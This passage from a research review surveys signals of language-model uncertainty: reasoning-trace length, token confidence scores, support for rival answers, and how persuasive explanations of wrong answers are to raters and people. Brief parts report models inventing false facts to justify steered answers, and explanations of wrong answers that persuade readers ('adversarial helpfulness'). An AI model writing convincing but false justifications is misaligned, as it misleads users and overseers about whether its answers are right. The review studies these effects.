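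Comparing several answers to the same question removes this problem. Weighted voting does this in effect, because it can help only if right samples look more confident than wrong ones to the same question. Althoubi's results therefore suggest that much of what simple confidence scores capture is the difficulty of the question, while NeuralConf's success suggests that there is also some difference between samples. Either kind of information can help a user decide whether to check an answer. The distinction matters more for the comparison with human fluency, since people are supposed to judge an answer by how it came to mind and not by a general impression that the question is hard.

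Multiple-choice tests distort the figures in another way. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, and no measure of its uncertainty can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy a, the chance of a correct guess is c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly. Althoubi shows that the share of questions it knows is K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and that the highest possible AUROC is:

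K / a + ½ × (1 − K) × c / a

The smaller Gemma-3 model answered 38.6% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. By this formula, it answered 18.1% of the questions correctly without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no signal could have scored above 0.735. The score for agreement, 0.605, is therefore less poor than it looks next to a score from an open-ended test.

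Agreement on such tests can also come from the layout of the options, as when a model picks option B in all eight samples because of its position. According to Althoubi, Ding (2026) found that shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement had come from a preference for certain positions.

Even a perfect correlation on a fair test would not show that the model itself uses the difficulty, because in all of these studies a researcher or a separate program computed the score.

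## Benchmark studies of reasoning length in models and people

The length of a reasoning trace is the easiest sign of generation difficulty to measure, because anyone who can see the trace can count its tokens. Reasoning models usually write more before a wrong answer than before a right one, so a long trace may reflect uncertainty, as hesitation can in a person. But a trace can also be long because the problem takes many steps. A person takes longer to work out 387 × 46 than 3 × 4 for the same reason, and may be just as sure of the result.

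### Trace length after reasoning training

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) scored confidence in each answer by trace length alone, with a shorter trace counting as higher confidence. They compared two ordinary Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to six reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, on subjects such as trivia, science and medicine, under three prompts.

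The average AUROC of output length ranged from 0.56 to 0.63 across the ordinary models and prompts, and from 0.60 to 0.76 for the reasoning models. Each reasoning model did better than the ordinary model of its size under every prompt. Althoubi quotes a later version of the paper, which gives the ranges as 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.62 to 0.79. For the reasoning models, length did about as well as the confidence they stated when asked. For the larger reasoning models, the sum of the two scores did better than either score alone in 110 of 120 comparisons, so length carried some information that stated confidence did not.

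These averages combine very different results across subjects. In OpenThinker2, one of the larger reasoning models, length had an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia, where the model answered 78% of questions correctly. On graduate-level questions from many fields, where it answered 46% correctly, the AUROC was 0.58. Users most need a warning when questions are very hard for the model, but Devic and colleagues found that length generally became less informative on those questions.

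The researchers traced much of the signal to "forking" tokens, where the model could easily have continued in another way. For each set of questions, they found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy, including "maybe" and "alternatively", and counted them in each trace. In OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.73 for length. On trivia, the count of "maybe" alone had the same AUROC as the length of the whole trace (0.81), although the researchers picked that word because it scored best of the 50. These results are consistent with long traces containing more hesitation, but they cannot show that doubt made the traces long, because a longer text contains more of almost every common word.

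Training could also have created the pattern artificially. GRPO, a common method of training on scored answers, divides the reward or penalty for each answer by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training can favor longer wrong answers. Devic and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that leaves out the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the increase did not depend on the division.

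The effect therefore does not require the division, but both gains were much smaller than those in most of the six reasoning models. All six had been trained at least partly to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, or came from a model that had. They may have copied the tendency to write long wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 rather than developed it independently.

### Length without reasoning training

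Althoubi disagrees that length is informative because of reasoning training. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the AUROC of output length averaged 0.872 in the four reasoning models tested and 0.878 in the four others, although Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would be more informative in the reasoning models. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 in all eight models and was highest in Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. On AMC, another set of mathematics problems, the AUROC of length reached 0.965.

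Althoubi proposes answer format as the explanation. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Even an ordinary model writes out its working on a mathematics problem (the two Gemma models averaged about 800 tokens on MATH-500), so its output can get longer as problems get harder. Most of the questions that Devic and colleagues used call for answers of similar length from an ordinary model.

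Format cannot be the whole explanation, because trivia questions are open-ended too. When Devic and colleagues asked for an answer and a numerical confidence, length on trivia had an AUROC of 0.61 in the larger ordinary model and 0.73 to 0.84 in the reasoning models of the same size. But the ordinary model's AUROC rose to 0.76 when the prompt asked for up to five guesses before the final answer. Length seems to become informative whenever a model writes out alternatives or working. Reasoning training makes models do this on questions they would otherwise answer in a few words.

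Length also carries over poorly from one benchmark to another. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks together than on MATH-500. In six of the models, no other signal fell further. Part of this drop must come from lucky guesses, since two of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. Another part may come from mixing subjects, because a 3,000-token trace is long for a simple sum but short for an olympiad problem.

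On some tasks, longer traces go with slightly better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scored models from 0 to 1 on how accurately and completely they identified causal relationships in a text. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.50 on the quarter of its answers with the shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with the longest. The correlations were weak in every model, and only two were statistically significant. A model that has to find many relationships may write more when it is thorough.

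### Hard questions produce both length and error

As with token probability, most of these scores come from comparing answers to different questions, so differences in question difficulty alone could explain them. In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions in 500 tokens each and gets 90 right, then answers 100 hard questions in 5,000 tokens each and gets 30 right. Within each group, every trace has the same length, so length can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yet over all 200 questions, length has an AUROC of 0.81, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions.

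Devic and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by using 10,000 mathematics problems that already had difficulty ratings. Reasoning length still distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance among problems with the same rating. But the control is rough because the ratings came from another language model, GPT-4o, and problems with the same rating could differ greatly in difficulty for the model solving them.

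Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, had a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) attempt 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K 16 times each, then compared right and wrong reasoning traces for the same problem. The right trace was shorter in about 72% of these pairs on MATH-500 and 64% on GSM8K (AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.636). Differences in problem difficulty can't explain this, because both traces in each pair were for the same problem.

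The result covers only the 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Mallappa also left out traces that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer. Counting them as wrong would have made length look even more informative.

### Confidence scores that partly measure length

Mallappa's main aim was to test whether a popular confidence score measures anything besides length. At each position in a trace, the score takes the 20 most probable tokens and computes their average negative log-probability:

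c = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log p20) / 20

The confidence score c is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability, because the other 19 candidates then have tiny probabilities. With only two candidates, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 would give 1.97, and an even split would give 0.69. DeepConf, a method for choosing among sampled traces, averages c over every stretch of 2,048 tokens and scores the trace by its lowest average, so one long low-confidence passage gives the whole trace a low score.

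Among traces for the same problem, DeepConf's score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH-500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, no better than trace length. When Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520. With so few problems, the true values could be as high as 0.61 and 0.58, so the score may still carry a weak signal independent of length.

The score depends on length because a model's confidence drifts slowly as it writes, so a longer trace is more likely to include a stretch of low confidence. Mallappa showed this by computing the score from the first 2,048 tokens of a MATH-500 trace and again from the first 6,144 tokens of the same trace. The score fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the confidence values within each trace, which removed the slow drift but kept the same values, reduced the fall to 0.15.

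*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in three much larger reasoning models on four benchmarks. Length alone had an average AUROC of 0.686, close to the 0.678 of semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers. The researchers then sorted the answers to each benchmark into ten groups by length and compared only answers within a group. Because answers in a group had similar lengths, the AUROC of length necessarily fell, to 0.524. Some other scores also fell, including a drop of 9.4 points for one method that runs the model five times.

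But average token entropy lost only 1.5 points and DeepConf only 1.8, which seems to contradict Mallappa. The results probably differ because Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Mallappa compared answers to the same problem. When the questions differ, two traces of equal length can come from an easy question and a hard one, and a confidence score can reflect that difference in difficulty. The models also differed greatly in size, so this explanation needs a test on larger models.

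Braun and colleagues also changed length directly by inserting irrelevant filler into reasoning traces while keeping the question and answer the same. The filler does not affect whether the answer is correct, so any change in a score comes from the filler. A score based only on length necessarily fails this test. Natural length may still be informative, though, because a model that writes 3,000 extra tokens unprompted may do so for a reason connected to its error. Comparing only traces of equal length can therefore discard real information about uncertainty along with irrelevant variation in length.

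### People and models on the same problems

If long reasoning traces resemble human hesitation, people should take longer on the problems that make models write more. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* and found that trace length predicted human response times, both among problems of the same type and across types. The comparison covered seven reasoning tasks, according to Wang (2026) in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*.

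The match is weak on some tasks. In Wang's reanalysis of the visual puzzles, the rank correlation between trace length and human time ranged from 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models, where 1 means an identical order. It was −0.05 in DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match when people and models inferred the best explanation for something. Arthur chose this task because its difficulty does not follow from the formal structure of the problem, so a model can't produce a human-like pattern just by counting logical steps. People and models also tended to make similar errors. The match was closer for all three models when Arthur let them explore several lines of reasoning.

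Other researchers dispute what such a match means, in an exchange that Wang summarises. Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not establish similar mechanisms. Vankov and colleagues found that making models reason more barely changed their accuracy on five of six tasks. Hu argued that a reasoning trace may be a kind of performance that helps the model produce an answer, and does not necessarily show how much effort the answer took.

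De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a regularity that needs explaining, whatever its mechanism. They also argued that traces are linked to accuracy and reflect the complexity of problems, and that a trace can predict human effort without faithfully recording the model's computation. These replies are a reasonable defence of the correlation. Vankov and colleagues' finding does not refute it either, since a model could need to write as much as it normally does even if it does not need to write more. But a correlation across problems would also appear if some problems required more steps from both people and models, without either hesitating.

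*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) adds that the match with human times did not change when two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models ran at three effort settings. If a higher setting lengthens every reasoning trace by about the same proportion, the problems stay in the same order. The match therefore depends on which problems take longer, and a trace's absolute length is hard to interpret unless the model's setting is known.

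### Successful and failed attempts at one problem

Wang asked whether a long attempt at a given problem is more likely to succeed or to fail. The main data came from H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Wang compared 4,091 human attempts with 1,637 attempts by six reasoning models, using this regression:

log t = a + b·c + d·(c × M) + solver + problem + error

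Here t is the time in seconds or the trace length in tokens, c is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The "problem" term accounts for how long each puzzle usually takes, and the "solver" term accounts for the different scales of seconds and tokens. The coefficient b measures how much longer successful human attempts were than failed ones at the same puzzle. The interaction coefficient, d, measures how much that difference changes for models.

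The interaction was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Because t is on a logarithmic scale, this means that the ratio of successful to failed length was only about half as large in models as in people (e^−0.66 = 0.52). When Wang fitted people and models separately, successful human attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones, while successful model traces were about 24% shorter. The separate slopes and the interactions for all three tasks were:

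| Task | Slope in people | Slope in models | Interaction in the joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | +0.24 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

The human result is surprising given the trivia experiments, in which students who failed took about four times as long as those who answered correctly. Some people apparently gave up early on the visual puzzles. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Accounting for the number of edits cut the human slope by about half, from 0.24 to 0.125. A short attempt at a puzzle can therefore mean that the person stopped trying, unlike a quick trivia answer, which usually means that the person knew it.

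On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had usually spent longer than those who failed. But people also spent less time on easy puzzles and solved them more often. These two effects almost cancelled out, so successful and failed human attempts took about the same time in the raw data.

The relational reasoning task gives much weaker support for a difference between people and models. When analyzed alone, the model data showed longer traces on successful attempts, as in people. The slope became −0.50 only when Wang fitted both groups together on the 58 problems they shared. In that joint fit, thousands of human attempts largely determine the expected length for each problem. If a problem is unusually hard for models but not for people, the regression does not fully correct for that difficulty, and the long failed traces on that problem make failure itself appear to be associated with length.

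Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few unusual problems could have changed the result. The evidence from the visual puzzles is more convincing because the model slope was negative in the separate fit as well. But the models solved few of these puzzles. QwQ-32B, for example, solved only 20 of 400.

Another limitation is that each model attempted each problem once, so the model slope compares a model that solved a puzzle with a different model that failed it, not two attempts by the same model. Mallappa's repeated samples allow the same-model comparison for one small model on mathematics, where wrong traces were again longer.

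Wang suggests that people stop when further effort no longer seems worthwhile, while models continue as long as their training favours more text. People use up time they could spend on other things, but a model has no similar reason to stop unless training penalises length. To test whether the extra text is useful, Wang proposes running the same model on the same problem repeatedly with randomly assigned token limits. If accuracy rises with the limit, long failures are a side effect of a sensible strategy. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra text isn't helping.

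Either result would leave open whether the model is uncertain about its final answer. A model may write a long trace because no answer has passed its own checks, and then give whatever answer it has. Another may reach a wrong answer immediately and stop. Trace length would alert a user to the first error but not the second.

### Hedging and repetition in failed traces

The wording of a trace might separate doubt from necessary work better than its length does. Wang compared right and wrong traces after accounting for length, problem and model. On the visual puzzles, wrong traces contained 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" and "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On relational reasoning, hedging did not differ reliably, but wrong traces had a less varied vocabulary and a rate of repeated five-word sequences that was 7.4 percentage points higher. Neither hedging nor repetition distinguished wrong traces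 on both tasks, so a detector that relied on one of them could easily miss errors on another kind of problem.

Hedge counts can also be a proxy for length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of hedges had an AUROC of 0.807. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance, after Althoubi removed the part of the hedge count that length could predict. The rate of hedging may still carry a little information. On problems that Mallappa's model sometimes got right, words such as "Wait" appeared 6.7 times per 1,000 tokens in wrong MATH-500 traces and 5.8 times in right ones.

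The model's token confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and then recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect traces, so a single "Wait" is poor evidence of an error, and it may come just before the model catches a mistake. *SELFDOUBT*, a method for detecting errors from the text of a trace, therefore measures whether explicit checking offsets the expressions of doubt.

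## Tests of whether wrong answers are harder to support

A model may write a long reasoning trace because it is searching for an answer, even if it could easily defend the one it ends up with. To study support separately from the search for an answer, researchers can give a model an answer and ask only for reasons. If wrong answers are harder to support, the reasons for them should be less probable, less coherent or less convincing. In the most direct test, the reasons for wrong answers were barely less probable. Other tests suggest that these reasons contain more errors and contrary evidence, but that readers often fail to notice.

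### Explaining an answer that may be false

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, tested this directly on GPT-3.5, now an old model. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. For each question, they gave the model an answer they knew to be right or wrong and asked it to explain why the answer could be correct. The instructions were the same in both cases.

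They then computed the average log-probability per token of each explanation. If GPT-3.5 had more trouble defending false answers, it should have assigned lower probabilities to the words in those explanations. The average was slightly higher for right answers, but the scores overlapped so heavily that they could hardly be used to distinguish the two sets of explanations.

One likely reason is that a low probability on a single false word has little effect on the average, especially in a long explanation. The request for support also makes false support more probable. After a request to explain why Sydney could be the capital of Australia, a sentence about Sydney's government buildings is a natural continuation.

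Becker and Soatto also scored the content of each explanation. They gave GPT-3.5 the question as a "premise" and the explanation as a "hypothesis", asked whether the hypothesis was correct given the premise, and recorded the probability of "true". They call this the entailment probability (one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is). A distinct group of explanations for wrong answers scored much lower than the rest.

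A question rarely entails the facts that answer it, so the check probably measures whether an explanation looks true as well as whether it fits the question. The check's wording also matters. When Becker and Soatto instead asked whether an explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, the model's replies did not distinguish explanations of right answers from explanations of wrong ones.

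### A confidence score from explanations

Becker and Soatto built the entailment check into a method for scoring confidence on multiple-choice questions. Here the model explains how to answer the question and does not have to defend an answer that someone else chose:

1. The model writes several explanations, usually five. The program keeps the explanations and discards the answers that follow them.
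2. The model rates each explanation with the entailment check. The program divides each rating by the sum of all the ratings, which gives weights that add up to 1.
3. The program adds one explanation at a time to the question and records the probability that the model then gives to each option.
4. The program averages these probabilities, using the weights from step 2.

The confidence in an answer is therefore:

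confidence = Σ weight of explanation × p(answer | question, explanation)

Suppose the model writes three explanations for the question about Australia's capital (the figures are invented):

| Explanation | Entailment rating | Weight | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founders chose Canberra as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Parliament meets in Canberra | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
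| Sydney is the largest city, so it must be the capital | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted confidence in Canberra is 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.80. With equal weights, it would be 0.65. The weights are meant to limit the influence of an explanation such as "the answer is always (a)", which would make the model very sure of option (a).

Ease of generation still affects the result, because the model is more likely to write explanations to which it assigns high probability. A misconception it has learned would therefore probably still get a high score.

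The method averaged an AUROC of 0.80 on GPT-3.5 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative, agreement between sampled answers. On GPT-4 the figures were 0.86 and 0.80. The difference on GPT-3.5 is negligible. The difference on GPT-4 is larger, but Becker and Soatto gave GPT-4 only 100 questions from each benchmark, and it got only about eight wrong on the physics benchmark. The method did especially well with GPT-4 on TruthfulQA (0.95, compared with 0.85 for the best alternative), although the misconceptions that benchmark tests should be the hardest errors to detect. The multiple-choice format may have helped, since the true answer was among the options.

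The entailment check contributed little to these scores. Giving all explanations equal weight lowered the AUROC on GPT-3.5 by less than 0.01 on average, perhaps because few of the sampled explanations were bad enough for the check to matter. Keeping the weights but counting only which option each explanation led to, and not how strongly the explanation favoured it, lowered the AUROC by about 0.04. So an explanation's coherence is a better predictor than its probability of whether the answer is right, but most of the method's success came from measuring how far the explanations favoured one option over the others.

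### Support for rival answers

A good explanation is evidence for an answer only if the model would have struggled to write an equally good one for a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and can write a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, a user should raise her confidence only from 60% to 63%:

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85) = 0.63

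If the model could explain only 30% of its wrong answers convincingly, a user's confidence should rise to 83% after she sees a convincing explanation. But she can't know from one explanation how often the model can convincingly explain wrong answers. She can learn more by asking the same model to defend the rival answers, because its general skill at writing convincing text will help all of them.

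Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, tested a method in which the model first writes a justification for every candidate answer, as if that answer were correct. The model is then given all the justifications in a second prompt and gives its best guesses and the probability of each. Li and colleagues ran this second step with the justifications in several orders and averaged the results.

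They compared the method with several variants on GPT-3.5. The averages below cover six benchmarks of sentiment, inference and common sense:

| What the model had before stating its confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| A justification for every candidate, in varied orders | 0.81 |
| One justification at a time, with the scores averaged | 0.75 |
| A justification for every candidate, in a fixed order | 0.74 |
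| Several ordinary reasoning traces | 0.72 |
| No added text | 0.71 |

Giving the model the same number of ordinary reasoning traces improved the score by only about 0.01. The model had written these from the question alone, so they could all favour the same answer. Support for rival answers therefore seems to matter more than additional reasoning. This agrees with the finding that people became better calibrated after writing a reason against their answer, while writing a reason for it made little difference.

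The method is less dependable than these averages suggest. On GLM-4, its AUROC on common-sense questions was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for agreement between sampled reasoning traces. When Becker and Soatto reran the method on GPT-3.5, they got 0.69 on the same common-sense benchmark for which Li and colleagues had reported 0.84. They suggest that the two teams used different questions, but that alone would seldom produce so large a gap with about 250 questions.

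Putting rival arguments in one prompt also makes the result depend on their order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how accurately three models judged statements before and after reading a debate. In one condition, all three improved when the argument for the correct statement came first and got worse when it came second. Gemma's accuracy went from 77.0% before the debate to 94.8% when the correct argument came first and 29.3% when it came second. Averaging over both orders reduces this problem, but a model whose judgments depend so heavily on order isn't evaluating the arguments well.

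### Confidence in made-up alternatives

Open-ended questions have no list of candidates, so the model has to invent the rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, do this without asking for any reasons. The model answers a question, produces several alternative answers (distractors), and rates each of them in a separate prompt. The method then divides its confidence in the original answer by the total:

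adjusted confidence = confidence in the answer / max(1, total confidence in all the answers)

In the paper's example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The adjusted confidence in each is 50%. If the model gave 60% to each of ten different years, the adjusted figure would be 10%. A model that had learned the year might give it 95% and the other years a combined 5%, and its adjusted confidence would still be 95%. The full method also uses a separate small model to check that the alternatives contradict the answer and do not repeat one another.

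Wang and Stengel-Eskin think models accept unfamiliar claims partly because the claims appear in the prompt. They tested this with 1,000 trivia questions and Qwen3-8B. The model's total confidence across its original answer and the alternatives was higher on average when the original answer was wrong. In some cases the total was close to zero, so the model had rejected every answer, including its own. But in many others it accepted several incompatible answers.

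Rating the answers separately is essential because a model that sees them all at once can simply make the percentages add up to 100, which removes the conflict. Li and colleagues found that a joint prompt worked better, but their separate prompts each contained one justification, and they averaged the resulting scores without dividing by a total.

The adjustment improved the ranking of answers. On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.85. On GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, it rose from 0.64 to 0.73 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and calibration error fell from 0.55 to 0.16. But the probability of the answer's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.80 on the same questions. The ease with which GPT-4.1 produced an answer therefore predicted its accuracy better than how strongly it favoured that answer over invented alternatives. Combining the adjusted confidence with agreement between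 samples gave an AUROC of 0.79 and much better calibration than token probability.

This method would probably miss a misconception too, because the model would reject the true answer along with the other rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin expected the total to be similar for misconceptions and facts. Rivals help expose answers that the model would accept only because it has no better answer, such as a random year of birth.

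### Flaws in the reasons for wrong answers

Some newer studies examined the content of explanations and found more problems in those for wrong answers. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) had a model explain labels for pieces of text. Supplying the correct label improved the explanations. Given an incorrect label, the model wrote repetitive, disorganised explanations that misread the text to make the label fit.

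*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) examined models' explanations of labels they had chosen themselves. A simpler, transparent classifier identified which words in each text counted for or against a label. Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned more of the words that counted against the predicted label and fewer that supported it. This could be because the models made more mistakes on texts with mixed evidence, rather than because they had trouble defending their errors. An honest explanation of any label for such a text would mention some words that count against it.

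*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to push it towards an incorrect answer before it began to reason. The model sometimes invented false facts from which the answer followed, and sometimes gave true facts from which it did not. Often both the facts and the logic were wrong. Checking only the logic would miss the first kind of failure, because the answer does follow from the invented facts.

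If wrong answers are harder to support, models should win more arguments when they defend right ones. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, debated questions about cause and effect on which they had given different answers. The debates changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. Part of this improvement may have come from DeepSeek-R1 deferring to Qwen3, which was already more accurate. But Qwen3 also corrected many of its own mistakes, which DeepSeek-R1's deference cannot explain.

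True answers had a much smaller advantage when the opponent was a person who knew little about the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On average, the model was more persuasive when its answer was true, but only with people who had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. Some false answers were hard for it to defend coherently. Most of the questions were also hard for people, with an average accuracy of 47% in an earlier test, so many participants may have been unable to recognise a bad argument.

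An answer could also be hard for a model to defend because it conflicts with the model's own view, whether or not that view is true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions that have no agreed answer. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their opinion on each question five times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models won more debates when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

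So models did not write worse when they defended views they had rejected. The judge in the debates was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions, which could explain the debate results. Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective, but that would not remove an opinion it already had.

### Convincing explanations after the fact

Many of the explanations that users read are written after the model has given its answer. Becker and Soatto found that these are less useful for measuring confidence. When GPT-3.5 explained its answers after giving them instead of before, their method's average AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.77, with a drop on all five benchmarks. A model that has already answered writes its explanation to support that answer, so the explanation is less likely to lead to a different one. However, *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before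 answering raises a model's confidence, especially in wrong answers.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well explanations help a reader detect errors. Their raters, three small language models, judged answers with and without the answering model's justification. Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification. Their score is the average accuracy with the justification across the four groups, so a rater that accepts every answer scores 0.5.

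Among seven models tested on mathematics and factual questions, the most accurate tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training on human preferences had a similar effect on one small model, Tulu 3.1. Before this training, the justification exposed 72% of the wrong answers to grade-school arithmetic problems that the rater had at first accepted, compared with 60% after it.

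Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes justifications of wrong answers sound more convincing. But a better model also makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining errors may be harder to spot regardless of how well it writes. Dividing the answers by the rater's first judgment only partly controls for this.

They also tested whether a model's own uncertainty could help raters. They ranked the answers by token probability, stated confidence or p(true), and rewrote the justifications of the least confident ones to sound unsure. If these scores identified wrong answers well, raters should have done best when only some of the justifications sounded unsure. In most cases they did best when all or none did, and the improvement was usually below 0.02. The scores may still have been better than chance, but apparently not by enough for the benefit of casting doubt on wrong answers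 to outweigh the harm of casting doubt on right ones.

Comparing each solution with others from the same model worked better for mathematics. A model rewrote the justification to point out where the solutions disagreed, and the score rose by 0.02 to 0.08. The same procedure did not consistently help with factual questions, where raters needed a stronger model to check the individual claims.

People have similar trouble judging one-sided explanations. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation. The acceptance rates below follow from the precision and recall that the study reports:

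| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| Answer and the full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. The arguments raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, so they may have carried some information about correctness. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, and differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. One such difference is that people who saw one side and people who saw both differed by 11 points in how often they accepted wrong answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites other studies in which people found explanations of wrong answers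 persuasive, an effect called "adversarial helpfulness" in one of the studies.

Models that are bad at avoiding mistakes can still explain them well. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their writers' ages and genders, then gave them the correct answers and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy when it saw the texts without any background (23%) and the highest average confidence (88%), yet it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations. Because the study used only three texts, it provides little evidence of how common this is.

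Some models also have trouble judging explanations they deliberately made bad. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write flawed reasons for answers, then asked the same models to evaluate those reasons. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the original instruction, the models averaged 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. GPT-5 scored −0.05 when the answer was right. It may have overlooked the flaws because the answer was right, or it may have failed to write flawed reasons. Either way, already accepting an answer can influence how a model judges its own support for it.

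### Asking a model for few or many reasons

Psychologists have asked people for either a few or many reasons for the same answer and then measured their confidence, but apparently no one has published this experiment with a language model. Li and colleagues came closest when they varied the number of justifications in the prompt. More justifications improved scores on both benchmarks they tried, but each one supported a different answer. The result therefore concerns how many rival answers the model considered, and doesn't measure how hard it is to find another reason for one of them.

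A researcher could easily run the basic experiment by asking a model for either two or twelve reasons supporting an answer, then recording p(true) for that answer. As with people, lower confidence after twelve reasons would suggest that difficulty reduced confidence, provided the later reasons were harder to produce.

Separating difficulty from content would be harder. With people, a researcher can give one person's list to someone else, who reads the same reasons without the effort of finding them. This would not work with an ordinary transformer, which computes the same internal values for a given text whether the model wrote it or the researcher pasted it into the same place. The researcher would instead have to compare lists that give the same reasons in more and less probable wording.

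## Studies of what models say about their confidence and effort

Researchers can also ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, or how much effort the answer took. These ratings usually predict errors better than chance, and reported effort sometimes predicts them better than reported confidence. But a model could report high effort either because it had trouble with a question or because it has learned that questions of that kind are hard. Most of the evidence fits the second explanation, although training can make a model's estimates follow its own answers more closely.

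### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask a model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, instead gave models ten categories, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Other researchers ask for several guesses with a probability for each, so that the model has to consider rival answers. Researchers can also ask only for a yes or no on whether the model can answer a question, or show it two questions and ask which one it is more likely to get right.

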